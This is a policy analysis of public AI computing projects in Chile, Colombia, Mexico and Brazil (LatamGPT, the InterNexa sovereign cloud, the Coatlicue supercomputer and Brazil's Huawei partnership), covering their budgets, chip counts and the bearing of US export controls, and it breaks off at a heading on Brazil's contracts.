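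The developers trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. A supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá, in the far north of Chile, was meant to train later versions. Marca Chile (2025), the country's promotional agency, wrote in June 2025 that the model was already training at centres such as Tarapacá. Later accounts that describe training on Amazon's cloud are more convincing, because the university was still installing the supercomputer in early 2026.

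The best evidence on the chips comes from Florez (2026), *Open Source Regional Llms*, a set of slides for a conference in Lima. He lists 70 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of training data, and "128/256 H200 GPUs" for the model. He does not explain why there are two chip counts. The developers may have used 128 chips for some of the work and 256 for the rest, and some of the chips may be the ones intended for Tarapacá. Reports from 2025 instead mention 50 billion parameters, and Mexico Business News' *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* gives 55 trillion, which is almost certainly a mistake.

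Florez also puts the training at "126M FLOPs", or 126 million operations, which one GPU would finish in a fraction of a second. The unit is probably wrong. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

That equals 126 million petaflops sustained for one second, so the slide seems to have left out "peta". If the H200s reached 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, which is typical, 128 of them would need about four weeks and 256 would need about two.

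This is a small training run. Brazil's upgraded Santos Dumont could have completed it in nine or ten days at the same efficiency, if the laboratory that runs it had cleared it of other users. By 2025 the region had a public computer large enough to train LatamGPT, though it was in another country and other users were waiting to use it.

#### Who paid

IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* puts the project's funding at $550,000, from CENIA's own budget and the Development Bank of Latin America (CAF). Mexico Business News attributes the $550,000 to CENIA alone and describes CAF's money as additional. Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT?* reports that Amazon gave $2 million in cloud credits, which it calls "a stopgap, not a strategy".

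If CAF's money is part of the $550,000, Amazon supplied almost four fifths of the total. That share somewhat overstates Amazon's contribution, since credits cost a cloud company less than their face value. The credits were still generous for the run described above, which takes roughly 88,000 GPU-hours. Spread over those hours, $2 million comes to about $23 per GPU-hour, several times the usual rent for an H200. The remaining credits could have paid for tests, failed runs and data processing.

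The Tarapacá supercomputer has a separate budget, with published figures ranging from $4.5 million to $10 million. The figures may refer to different stages of the project, or the highest may include money from SCAI-Lab, which the university belongs to. At $40,000 per chip, $5 million would buy about 125 H200s and $10 million about 250, close to the two numbers on Florez's slide. Nvidia would then be the main supplier of Chile's largest public AI machine. The university expected the machine to be ready in the first half of 2026, but it is unclear whether it was running by December.

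LatamGPT's developers wanted more independence from foreign companies. Aisén Etcheverry, then head of the science ministry, told Mexico Business News that the capacity to build AI "cannot be concentrated in a few companies or nations". Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, spoke of "some independence" in deciding how AI affects society. With the first version, the developers gained independence over the data and the model, which they can publish and change as they like, but not over the computers. Moving to Tarapacá would give a Chilean university control over the machine, but the university would still depend on Nvidia for new chips.

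A Brookings commentary also raises doubts about whether Latin American institutions can keep funding the project for years. According to the commentary, many of the region's best researchers leave for better salaries, and developers will build on the model only if people use it, which they will do only if it is better than what they have. More GPUs would partly help with adoption, but not with funding or keeping researchers.

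### Chile's new government

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026. As far as is known, his government has not publicly cancelled LatamGPT or the university machines. CENIA was still looking for partners in September, when it discussed research, training and high-performance computing with the University of La Serena, according to El Mostrador's *Impulsan colaboración para fortalecer el supercómputo y la inteligencia artificial en Coquimbo* (2026).

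The new government's most visible decision was an agreement with OpenAI to bring AI into state services, which the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026) reports that she said Chile was the first Latin American country to establish such a direct collaboration. 24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026) lists the stated aims as speeding up paperwork, protecting data and improving health care and services to the public.

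The agreement with OpenAI weakens one practical reason for a public computer. If ministries get their AI from OpenAI, they have less need of LatamGPT, which already had few guaranteed users. The agreement does not by itself reverse Boric's policy, since a government can use OpenAI's models and still support its own.

### Colombia's AI policy and the first computing centres

In August 2024 Gustavo Petro's government proposed two large AI computing centres, in Usme, a district of Bogotá, and in the nearby town of Zipaquirá, according to Gobierno de Colombia (2024). The technology ministry, MinTIC, later described more than 500 billion pesos of spending on AI, citing planned faculties of quantum science in the same two places, an AI faculty in Manizales and 60 training centres. The government may have turned the computing centres into teaching buildings or planned both. There is no sign that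 either place has a large public computer.

Colombia's national AI policy, CONPES 4144, followed on 14 February 2025, a month after the US rule. It is named after the council that approves the country's main economic and social policies. The policy aims to address Colombia's low capacity to research, develop and adopt AI, and data and infrastructure is one of its six areas of work (CONPES, 2025). It includes 106 actions and 479 billion pesos ($115.9 million) in spending by 2030, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. If the money were split equally among the six areas, data and infrastructure would get about $19 million, some of which would go to databases and networks rather than compute.

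Colombia's existing public machine is tiny compared with any of these plans. Even with the upgrade the government proposed in 2024, it would have matched only about two H100s at 64-bit precision.

### The Emirati partnership and InterNexa

Four days before the council approved the AI policy, news came that Colombia and the United Arab Emirates had agreed on a more expensive project. They would build three data centres in the Caribbean city of Santa Marta, with more than $80 million in investment and up to 30 megawatts of power, according to Convergencia Latina's *With support from United Arab Emirates, three data centers to be installed* (2025). The telecommunications company InterNexa would connect them. Petro's office said the aim was the sovereignty and security of state data.

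The Diplomatic Insight reported that Emirati companies were to build and operate the centres with Colombian organisations. The data would have stayed in Colombia, but foreign companies would have had a large part in running the machines. Petro later met G42, the main Emirati AI group. According to Energy Magazine, another official at the meeting said the three centres would allow Colombia to develop a sovereign cloud and AI models. G42's subsidiary Presight had already signed a memorandum with Colombia's science ministry, whose minister, Yesenia Olaya, spoke of making the country a regional hub (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Presight, Ministry of Science, Technology of Colombia to boost joint research*).

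Colombia's agreement with the Emirates, four weeks after the diffusion rule, would have been a poor way to get around it. The rule put the Emirates in the same middle group as Colombia, and G42 relied on American chips and had Microsoft as an investor.

A year later Colombia approved a larger project of the same kind, with InterNexa in charge. The money comes from the tenth of oil and mining royalties that Colombia reserves for science. A board of national officials, departmental governments and universities decides how to spend it. In OCAD de CTeI's *Acuerdo No. 65 del 23/02/2026* (2026), the board approved 721.7 billion pesos for a "sovereign cloud" in data centres with Tier III certification, an industry reliability grade unrelated to the US country tiers. At the exchange rate Access Partnership used, that is about $175 million, one and a half times the budget of the whole AI policy.

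| Source | Billion pesos |
|---|---|
| Royalties for science | 630.0 |
| InterNexa, in kind | 74.5 |
| Central de Inversiones, in kind | 14.9 |
| University of Magdalena | 2.3 |

The city of Santa Marta and the department of Magdalena each added two million pesos, less than $500. The financing is now Colombian, with no Emirati company among the contributors, though one may supply equipment or services.

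The agreement doesn't specify the chips, supplier or computing speed, so it doesn't show whether the data centres will hold thousands of AI accelerators or mostly ordinary servers. About four fifths of the royalty money is scheduled for 2026, which suggests large early purchases or construction. InterNexa has 48 months to finish the work in Santa Marta and the neighbouring municipality of Zona Bananera.

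#### Warnings about the project

Several members of the board had misgivings before the vote. Colombia's inspector general, the Procuraduría, had published an alert about the tender on 2 February 2026 after visiting the science ministry. At the board's meeting ten days later, Leonardo Galindo, a university representative, asked to postpone the decision until the Procuraduría gave a clear opinion. He also complained that, unlike in earlier calls, technical staff had not examined the project in advance, according to the minutes (OCAD de CTeI, *Acta No. 66*, 2026).

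Enrique Vera, a university rector, replied that outside reviewers had given the proposal a high score and that nobody doubted its technical side. The records disagree on the score, which is 98.33 in the meeting's agenda and 78.33 in the final agreement. InterNexa did not beat any rival on quality, because the ministry had rejected the other two bids for lacking certificates that the rules required at the time of application. Olaya told the board that no oversight body had suspended the tender and that the Procuraduría had been satisfied with the ministry's answers.

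The dispute continued after the approval. In October 2026, *InterNexa, data centers y la “nube soberana”* (Silva Numa, 2026), an investigation for the newspaper El Espectador, reported that people within Petro's government had warned of serious flaws in the project and that their superiors had not listened.

By then Petro had left office. The government that succeeded him in August 2026 presented its technology plan for 2026–2030 on 2 September. It wants to shift its policy focus from internet connections to skills, AI and innovation (El País, *Gobierno presenta Plan TIC 2026-2030*, 2026). The new technology minister, Alexandra Falla, also called cybersecurity a matter of state (Gómez Goyeneche, *Estos son los cinco pilares que anunció MinTic*, 2026). It is unclear whether the government will continue the InterNexa project, change it or try to recover the money. There is also no evidence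 that any of the planned data centres was operating by December.

### Could the US tiers have affected these plans?

The 256 H200s on Florez's slide are about 15% of the diffusion rule's yearly limit for small orders, which was about 1,700 H100s per buyer.

The other projects' budgets give a rough upper limit on the compute they can buy. The table shows this limit if the whole budget is spent on chips, at $40,000 for an H200 and $60,000 for a newer GB300, with servers and networks included. A GB300 scores 60,000 TPP, so each dollar spent on GB300s buys about one TPP.

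| Project | Budget, $ million | Share of yearly limit with H200s | Share with GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapacá supercomputer, Chile | 4.5–10 | 7–15% | 17–37% |
| SCAI-Lab, Chile | 7 | 10% | 26% |
| Emirati data centres, Colombia | 80 | 118% | 297% |
| InterNexa data centres, Colombia | 175 | 257% | 650% |

Chile could not have reached the limit with either machine. Even if BIS had treated the Chilean state as one buyer, the two budgets combined would not have been enough to reach it.

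Colombia's case is less clear, because its budgets also have to pay for buildings, cooling and ordinary servers. InterNexa would have had to spend almost 40% of its money on H200 accelerators, or about 15% on GB300s, to exceed a year's allowance. An exporter could then have applied for an ordinary licence, and a $175 million purchase would have used only 22% of Colombia's national cap. The 30 megawatts promised for the Emirati centres could have powered roughly 15,000 GB300s, enough to exceed the cap, but those chips would have cost about $900 million.

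The timing also matters. Washington withdrew the rule nine months before Colombia approved the InterNexa project, so only the Emirati plan overlapped with it.

The Chilean and Colombian officials quoted above spoke about culture, state data, scientific capacity and dependence on a few companies or countries. None gave US export policy as a reason for a choice. Etcheverry's remark about "nations" could include the United States and its control of chips, but she was talking about who builds AI systems. Neither government seems to have commented publicly on the tiers. A shortage of money is enough to explain Chile's small machines, and Colombia's difficulties have been with the tender and the project itself.

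Argentina has relied more on private American investment. President Javier Milei's government offers large investors lower taxes and 30 years of stable rules. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia of up to 500 megawatts, costing up to $25 billion. The letter does not oblige either company to build anything. OpenAI would buy computing power there, so the project would bring a lot of hardware to Argentina but would not make it public. At about two kilowatts per chip, the site could run 250,000 GB300s, which is 19 times the national cap under the diffusion rule. Chips owned by a US cloud company with universal status would not have counted towards that cap. Argentina's main public supercomputer is still the weather service's Clementina XXI.

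## Mexico's Coatlicue supercomputer

Mexico has planned a far larger public computer than Chile or Colombia. On 26 November 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum's government announced Coatlicue, a 314-petaflop supercomputer named after an Aztec goddess. It was to have 14,480 GPUs and a budget of 6 billion pesos, and to take 24 months to plan, build and start up. By October 2026 the government had chosen a site in Mexico City and was studying the soil there, but had not announced a chip supplier.

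### Planned uses

*Comunicado 48/2025* (2025), the announcement by Mexico's science ministry, Secihti, lists four purposes for Coatlicue: solving public problems that need a lot of computing, serving scientific research, supporting start-ups, and selling computing services to companies under a self-financing model. The subjects include storms, water shortages, public health, semiconductors, astrophysics and AI.

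Officials have since talked mostly about using Coatlicue for tax enforcement and weather forecasting. Jorge Luis Pérez, who coordinates infrastructure at the government's digital agency (ATDT), wants to search 41 billion invoices for signs of companies that issue false ones, according to *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* (Vazquez, 2026). The weather service would use more than 76 years of records to improve its forecasts. Luis Alfonso Villa Vargas of the National Polytechnic Institute (IPN), who helps coordinate the project's technical side, sees the state oil company Pemex as a main beneficiary. He argues that a model that raised the chance of striking oil by 10% would save enough to pay for dozens of such machines.

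These tasks need different hardware. Weather models and oil exploration rely on 64-bit arithmetic, while a neural network that flags suspicious invoices can use 16 bits or fewer. The announcement does not give the numerical precision used for the 314-petaflop figure.

### What the 314 petaflops measure

Dividing 314 petaflops by 14,480 GPUs gives 21.7 teraflops per GPU. An H100 reaches 67 teraflops at 64 bits and 989 at 16 bits, so the 314-petaflop figure must refer to 64-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, about 320 H100s would reach 314 petaflops.

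The government's comparisons also suggest that Coatlicue's speed is stated for 64-bit arithmetic. It calls Coatlicue seven times as powerful as Brazil's Pégaso. IntelliNews' *Mexico to build $327mn supercomputer as it races to close AI gap* (2025) puts Pégaso at 42 petaflops, which is its theoretical 64-bit speed.

Even at 64-bit precision, 21.7 teraflops is slow for a modern chip, since Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, reaches 19.5. If Coatlicue had 14,480 H100s, its theoretical speed would be 970 petaflops at 64 bits and about 14,300 at 16 bits. The government therefore either greatly understated the machine's speed or overstated the number of GPUs.

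MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer in Barcelona whose operators are helping to design Coatlicue, may explain the mismatch. It has the same theoretical speed, according to BSC's *MareNostrum 5*, a page from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Catalan News' *Experimenting with Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 supercomputer* compares it to 380,000 laptops. Several of the published figures are close:

| | MareNostrum 5 | Coatlicue, as announced |
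|---|---|---|
| Theoretical speed | 314 petaflops | 314 petaflops |
| GPUs | 4,480 | 14,480 |
| Servers | 7,600 in the two main sections | about 7,500 chassis |
| Equivalent in ordinary computers | 380,000 | 375,000 to 400,000 |

Mexican officials may have used MareNostrum 5 as a template, and the extra 10,000 GPUs may be an error. With 4,480 GPUs, Coatlicue would reach 70 teraflops per GPU, close to an H100's 64-bit speed. But no official has corrected the GPU count, and the IPN repeated it in April 2026.

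The planned electricity supply fits the larger figure of 14,480 GPUs better. Coatlicue needs about 20 megawatts, according to *The IPN*, an article from the institute's news agency (Chávez Fragoso, 2026). The GPU section of MareNostrum 5 draws 4.2 megawatts in the Linpack test (TOP500's *MareNostrum 5 ACC*). At the same power per GPU, Coatlicue's GPUs would draw about 13 megawatts, leaving some for ordinary processors and cooling. A copy of both main sections of MareNostrum 5 would need only about 10 megawatts, based on efficiency figures in a presentation from the Barcelona centre (Girona, 2024). However, the government may have asked for spare power to expand the machine later.

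The difference between 14,480 and 4,480 H100s matters most for AI. At full 16-bit speed, the larger version could finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than a day, and the smaller in under three days. Either would be far ahead of any existing public machine in the region, but the larger could do more than three times as much AI work.

### Whether the budget is enough

The budget of six billion pesos was worth about $327 million when the government announced the project, or $22,600 per GPU. It has to cover servers, network, storage and probably the building. By March 2026 the peso had risen and the budget was worth $340 million, according to E&E News' *Mexico bets on supercomputer to combat extreme weather events* (2026), which adds only about $900 per GPU.

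The table shows what the original budget would buy if Mexico spent all of it on one type of chip, at the same rough prices used for Chile and Colombia ($40,000 for an H200 and $60,000 for a GB300).

| Chip | Cost of 14,480, $ million | Number that $327 million buys | Their theoretical 64-bit speed, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 579 | about 8,200 | about 550 |
| GB300 | 869 | about 5,450 | about 7 |

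Mexico can therefore probably afford the planned speed but not the planned number of GPUs. About 4,700 H200s would reach 314 petaflops for $187 million, leaving $140 million for everything else. Mexico would need a discount of more than 40% to buy 14,480 H200s, and would then have nothing left for a building.

The cost of MareNostrum 5 supports this estimate. The machine cost €151.4 million and the whole project €202 million, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *Inauguration of MareNostrum 5*. The machine's price comes to about €34,000 per GPU, but that includes the cost of thousands of servers without GPUs. Mexico has budgeted considerably more for the same speed and would be buying several years later.

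Even 14,480 GB300 chips would reach only about 19 petaflops at 64 bits, the precision the government seems to have used for its 314-petaflop target. The government could meet that target with older Nvidia chips or accelerators built for scientific work. If it prefers the latest AI chips, it will have to abandon the target or quote the speed at a lower precision.

### The search for a site

José Merino, the head of ATDT, said in November 2025 that construction would begin in January and proceed in seven stages, according to Jalisco TV. A specialist committee was to choose the location that same month (Riviera Maya News' *Mexico unveils Coatlicue, Latin America's most powerful supercomputer*). Mexico News Daily's *Mexico’s eagerly awaited supercomputing program launches* reported that the government wanted a place with water, electricity, good connections and little earthquake risk. The government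 was still looking for a site at the end of April.

The committee first met on 5 June 2026 and announced that Coatlicue would be housed at the IPN's Zacatenco unit, in the north of Mexico City (Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026)). The announcement does not explain how Zacatenco met the criteria, even though Mexico City has a long history of destructive earthquakes and water shortages. The site's advantages probably include the nearby researchers and the IPN's existing connections.

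In October, Pérez gave the location as the unit of Cinvestav, a research centre, in the borough of Gustavo A. Madero. This is in the same area as the "IPN, Zacatenco unit" but may not be the same plot. That phrase may have been a loose description of Cinvestav's site, since Cinvestav's full name describes it as a centre of the IPN and its main campus is next to the institute's in Zacatenco. But Cinvestav has its own management and budget, and it is not on the list of committee members published in June. If Coatlicue is going onto its land, the government may need a separate agreement with it.

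The committee's members are the science ministry, ATDT, two public research centres, the IPN, the National Autonomous University (UNAM) and the national network of technological institutes. Its technical advisers come from the navy, the tax authority, the social security institute, two state development banks and the Barcelona centre. The ministry had promised a governing board that would include the private sector, but no company is among the members or advisers.

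### The state of construction

The government had only installed the committee, meaning it had sworn in the members, when El Universal's headline in June said it had installed the supercomputer (Sánchez (2026), in *Instalan Supercomputadora Coatlicue en Zacatenco del IPN*). Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”* reported the next day that work would start in August and take two years, which moved completion from late 2027 to mid-2028.

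Merino presented progress on Coatlicue at Sheinbaum's morning press conference on 24 September, according to Vanguardia's *Pepe Merino anuncia avances de la supercomputadora Coatlicue durante conferencia de Sheinbaum* (2026). The progress was probably modest, because Sociedad Noticias' summary of the conference, *¿Qué dijo Claudia Sheinbaum en su conferencia de prensa* (2026), lists AI as one of five areas in Merino's report and mentions a new Lego warehouse, but omits Coatlicue. Vanguardia's *Coatlicue* (2026), published the same day, says that Mexico "invested" 6 billion pesos, although there is no sign that the government had spent most of the money.

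In a radio interview that Vazquez reported on 5 October, Pérez said the project was in the soil-study and permit stage, and that ATDT was working with the state electricity company and the grid operator to secure the power supply. Construction had apparently not begun, two months after the latest starting date. No later report of building work had been found by December.

The government also had not named a chip maker or an integrator, the company that joins servers, network and cooling into a working machine. In April, Villa Vargas expected it to sign contracts in 2026 and receive the components in 2027. He said Mexico would have to order about eight months ahead because of worldwide demand, and that the technology it would buy was not yet on the market, as Chávez Fragoso reports. Installation and testing would take several more months. Even if Mexico placed the order in early 2027, the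 machine could hardly be ready before 2028.

### What Barcelona supplies

Mexico signed a memorandum with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center on 19 November 2025, a week before it announced Coatlicue's specifications. The centre provides technical advice, training and temporary computing power. Villa Vargas says Mexico and the centre are jointly defining Coatlicue's architecture and operating model. This gives Mexico an experienced adviser on which chips to buy but does not commit it to MareNostrum 5's suppliers.

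The memorandum also created a Mexican Supercomputing Centre inside the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre. Researchers from Mexico's weather service use MareNostrum 5 there and are standardizing the country's weather data. Other projects deal with appointments at the social security institute and with false invoices.

Secihti's *México avanza en la construcción de la Supercomputadora más grande* (2025) says the Mexican specialists will process this data "with total sovereignty". That is hard to reconcile with the arrangement, because the computer is in Spain, European institutions helped pay for it, and Mexico's access depends on an agreement with a foreign centre. Mexico may decide which data to send and what to calculate, but it does not own or operate the machine.

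The arrangement reduces the project's exposure to US export rules for now. Mexico is using Nvidia GPUs that Spain has already installed, and Spain was one of the 18 allies the diffusion rule exempted. No Mexican official seems to have given this as a reason for choosing Barcelona. A simpler explanation is that the centre already had ties with the IPN and runs one of Europe's most powerful machines.

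ATDT has promised that Coatlicue will be "100% Mexican". Knobloch reports in *Mexico to Receive National Supercomputer* that Pérez contrasted it with the region's largest machine, which he said belonged to a private company. He may have meant Pégaso, but its owner, Petrobras, is state-controlled. Coatlicue's ownership and staff could be entirely Mexican, but Mexico makes no advanced accelerators and will have to import them.

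### The national cluster and the AMD agreement

On 18 June 2026 the science ministry and ATDT signed a letter of intent with nine universities and research centres to form a national computing cluster. The members include UNAM, Cinvestav, the University of Guadalajara and the University of Sonora, which owns Yuca (Secihti, 2026). They plan to link their existing computers and expertise, and Coatlicue is to lead the network later. UNAM's rector, Leonardo Lomelí, said the letter proposed expanding computing resources on the basis of scientific merit and expected impact.

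The cluster adds few accelerators by itself because Mexico's existing public machines are small. It could help researchers at universities without a supercomputer, and give future Coatlicue users somewhere to test their programs. UNAM is also buying a system with at least 3 petaflops, which would be faster than Yuca. UNAM (2026) gives this figure at 64-bit precision, whereas the government's announcement of Coatlicue doesn't state the precision.

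The agreement with AMD, a memorandum of understanding, followed on 18 August. Under it, the company and the science ministry will organise training, workshops, seminars and other academic work on AI, supercomputing and chips (Secihti, 2026). Neither side announced a purchase, discount or donation of hardware. AMD names Coatlicue only as an example of the projects Mexico is promoting, though it also says the agreement will help identify areas for collaboration on technology infrastructure.

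AMD plainly hopes to sell chips, since it sent its senior vice president for global AI markets and its sales director for Spanish-speaking Latin America to the signing. It would also be easier for Mexico to choose AMD's accelerators if researchers learned to program them. AMD designed the main chips in Frontier and El Capitan, two of the most powerful American supercomputers for science, so it would be a natural candidate for a machine with a 64-bit performance target. But the memorandum does not show that Mexico has chosen AMD.

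### Doubts about the project

A few days after the announcement, TecnetOne's *Coatlicue* (2025) argued that Mexico lacked the data, skilled people and infrastructure to make good use of the machine. TecnetOne is a technology vendor that might benefit from public spending in these areas, but its objections are reasonable.

**Data.** The work in Barcelona partly confirms that Mexico's data is not ready, because the weather service had to start by standardising its records. The Barcelona work is also the government's best answer to this problem, since the agencies can clean their data before Coatlicue arrives. Tax records should be easier because Mexican companies already issue electronic invoices in a standard format. In June, Secihti listed information security among the technical committee's aims but did not say how the data would be protected. The agencies would have to send data to Coatlicue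 for processing, so they would need secure connections and rules about what the machine's operators can see.

Mexico plans to train Coatlicue's operators in Barcelona. The IPN teaches supercomputing to its students and has 50 researchers in the field, according to Villa Vargas. He says the Barcelona training will consist of two-year postdoctoral posts and doctorates at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia. A postdoctoral researcher who started in the second half of 2026 would return in the second half of 2028, around the time the machine might open. Mexico would then have to persuade these specialists to stay in public jobs.

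Coatlicue's cooling system needs a water supply, but officials have not said how much it will use. The amount depends on the design. A closed circuit recirculates the same water and loses little, though it still has to release the heat somewhere. If evaporation removed all the heat from a 20-megawatt machine at full power, it would use about 700 cubic metres of water a day, roughly as much as several thousand residents. Dry coolers would avoid most of this, but they use more electricity in hot weather. UNAM has chosen a waterless liquid cooling system for its new cluster, though that machine is much smaller.

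Mexico has avoided one form of obsolescence by not ordering chips too early, but Coatlicue will still age quickly. MareNostrum 5's GPU section fell from eighth in the TOP500 in November 2023 to 14th two years later, although it got no slower. If Coatlicue achieved the same share of its theoretical speed in the Linpack test as that section did, it would measure about 220 petaflops, which would probably have put it just outside the top ten in November 2025. The prediction that it will be among the world's ten largest is therefore doubtful for 2028.

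Villa Vargas expects Mexico to renew the machine every five years and move the older equipment to other parts of the country. This is sensible, but it turns a single purchase into a recurring expense. Spending another 6 billion pesos every five years would average 1.2 billion a year, and there is no sign that the government has set this money aside. Electricity for 20 megawatts would cost about $17.5 million a year at an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Selling computing time to companies could cover some of these costs, but it would leave less for researchers.

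### Mexico's AI server factories

Mexico assembles far more AI hardware than its public institutions own. Taiwanese manufacturers run large electronics plants there, mainly to supply American customers. In October 2024, one of them, Foxconn, said the plant it was building in Mexico would be the world's largest for servers with Nvidia's GB200 chips.

The GPUs come from Asia. Workers in Mexico fit boards into servers and servers into racks, then connect and test them before trucks take them across the border. Mexico is close to American data centres, which makes it easier to deliver finished racks that can weigh more than a tonne. The American customer owns the computing power, while Mexico gets jobs, exports and experience with the equipment.

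One of Nvidia's current large racks holds 72 GPUs, six times as many as Yuca. About 200 such racks would hold all 14,480 GPUs announced for Coatlicue. A factory in Mexico could probably assemble them, and the government could make local assembly a condition of its tender, but it has not announced such a plan. Villa Vargas expects the processors to arrive already mounted in racks but does not specify where the racks would be assembled.

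Local assembly would make repairs easier and keep more of the money in Mexico, but it would not give the country control over its chip supply, because the factories use components that foreign companies design and allocate. The US government recognised the industry's importance when it exempted private manufacturers from the 2025 caps, but the exemption did not cover public supercomputers.

### US rules and the choice of supplier

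The science ministry's five announcements on Coatlicue, the cluster, and the agreements with Barcelona and AMD do not mention US export controls or the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement. When officials mention sovereignty, they relate it to Mexico's data, science and technical skills. They have not announced a supplier, so there is no final choice to attribute to the export controls or the trade agreement.

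US rules had little influence on the original plan because Mexico announced Coatlicue six months after Washington withdrew the caps. Whether the machine would have exceeded those caps depends on its chips. The November 2026 licence requirement does not cover Mexico. US controls apply equally to AMD and Nvidia, so the choice between them is more likely to depend on price, delivery times and 64-bit speed. Price and delivery decided that choice for Yuca.

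Buying accelerators from a Chinese supplier such as Huawei could cause Mexico trouble with the American customers its server factories depend on, and in the trade agreement review that was due in 2026. It would also carry the legal risk that BIS has warned about. The government therefore has strong reasons to buy American chips even if nobody in Washington asks it to. This is an inference from Mexico's position, and no official appears to have said it publicly.

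US rules could also affect how Mexico runs the machine, because the government wants to sell computing time to companies. The November rule's limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers would be about 5% of the computing power of a Coatlicue with 14,480 H100s, and possibly less with newer chips. Chinese companies are unlikely to be major users of a public research computer, but the operator would have to know who owns its business customers.

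## Brazil's decision to buy from both the United States and China

Brazil decided to have two chip suppliers while Mexico was still looking for one. On 20 August 2026, Lula's government announced a supercomputer that it expected to contain Nvidia chips and a separate computing project with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. Both are part of the national AI plan, which until then had included only one machine.

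### The August package

About a week earlier, Luciana Santos, the science minister, had said that the government rewrote the plan to buy one American and one Chinese supercomputer, both among the world's ten most powerful, according to The Brazilian Report. The two would cost R$2 billion, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). The 2024 plan had set aside R$1.8 billion for one machine in the top five, so Brazil would spend slightly more to get two machines but aim for a lower ranking.

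When Lula presented the package, its American and Chinese halves no longer matched. The American machine, which the government wants to buy through a public tender, still had a top-ten target and a stated speed of 7,200 petaflops. The government called the Chinese half "supercomputing infrastructure" and gave it a budget but apparently no speed or ranking.

| Part of the package | Budget | Partner |
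|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer in Rio Grande do Norte | about R$1 billion | winner of the tender |
| Computing infrastructure in Rio de Janeiro | R$1.276 billion over five years | Huawei and iFlytek |
| Chip design on the RISC-V architecture | not stated | Spain |
| Brazilian cloud | not stated | private companies |
| Centre for algorithmic transparency | R$40 million | Federal University of Minas Gerais |

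The R$40 million comes from the Brazilian government's budget table of April 2025 and may have changed since.

The first two items add up to R$2.276 billion, which explains the R$2.3 billion that Ayres reported for Reuters. Lusa's *Government announces €375M to develop AI, supercomputer* (2026) gives R$2.2 billion, probably the same sum rounded down. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) gives the highest total, R$2.5 billion, including R$1 billion for the supercomputer and more than R$1.3 billion for "advanced computing and chip development". The remaining R$200 million or so may pay for the cloud, the transparency centre or the work with Spain, but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

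The national science fund (FNDCT) is to pay for the projects in phases, which lets the government slow either of the two large ones without cancelling it. The government may also have to take money from other projects. MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* allocates R$3.0 billion to all AI infrastructure, including the original supercomputer, regional computing centres, university equipment and chip development. If the two new projects take R$2.276 billion of that, about R$720 million is left for the other items, which were to receive R$1.19 billion. The government could avoid this cut by charging some of the Rio project to its separate budget for language models.

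### The project with Huawei and iFlytek

Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and Ascend accelerators. iFlytek began in speech recognition and now also develops large language models. Their Brazilian partner, the National Education and Research Network (RNP), connects the country's universities and research institutes to the internet. RNP will carry out the project, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026).

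At the August exchange rate, the budget of R$1.276 billion is worth about $246 million, or $49 million a year. The partners will use the computers mainly to develop general and industry-specific language models. LatinNews' *Brazil’s gov’t to invest in supercomputer project* (2026) cites a Folha de S. Paulo report that they aim to train a model for Spanish as well as Portuguese. A Spanish-language model could find users in neighbouring countries, where it would compete with LatamGPT.

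It is unclear who will own the equipment. RNP's role suggests a Brazilian public owner, but the Chinese companies could instead keep the machines and provide computing as a service for five years. According to *中企出海3.0，从世界工厂到造AI基建* (财经无忌, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business blog, Huawei will supply the computing power, while iFlytek will handle security, build the models and offer "standardised token products", meaning metered access to the models. The commentary is not a statement from either company. If it is right, iFlytek would have a large part in running the system, and Brazil's control would depend on whether its own staff hold the administrator passwords and can run the system without the supplier's.

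No announcement names the chips. They will very probably be Ascends, since Huawei designs Ascends and iFlytek already works on Chinese hardware. People's Daily Online, in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing power* (2026), reports that in October 2026 iFlytek released a 293-billion-parameter model that runs on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Neri (2026), in *DeepSeek e Huawei desenvolvem software para chips Ascend*, describes one of Huawei's newer products, a system that joins 128 Ascend 950 chips. Brazil might receive that generation or a later one.

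In its press release, the government promised technology transfer, joint research, training for professionals and a "sovereign software stack", the programs between the chips and the finished AI application. It did not specify which designs or source code Brazil would receive. According to Xinhua's *Expertos destacan avance de China en IA y cooperación tecnológica con Brasil* (2026), Eugênio Vargas Garcia, who heads the foreign ministry's technology department, told a seminar in Rio on 2 September that cooperation should include technology transfer, training for engineers and support for local industry. He said that "simply buying machines and installing them in Brazil" would fall short of what the government wants.

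The more detailed commitments concern training and exchanges. The science ministry, the state IT company Serpro and iFlytek have signed a separate cooperation protocol that covers researcher exchanges, courses, technical visits and scholarships, according to Digital Watch's *Serpro joins Brazil-China AI cooperation protocol*. Such training could teach Brazilians to run Ascend systems and adapt models to them, but designing an accelerator requires different skills.

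Brazil also wants technology transfer from bidders for the American machine, so that goal alone does not explain why it wanted a Chinese partner. In its draft terms for that purchase, LNCC (2026) asks bidders for measurable commitments on technology transfer and training, and for help developing a national AI software stack.

#### Whether Brazil has signed a contract

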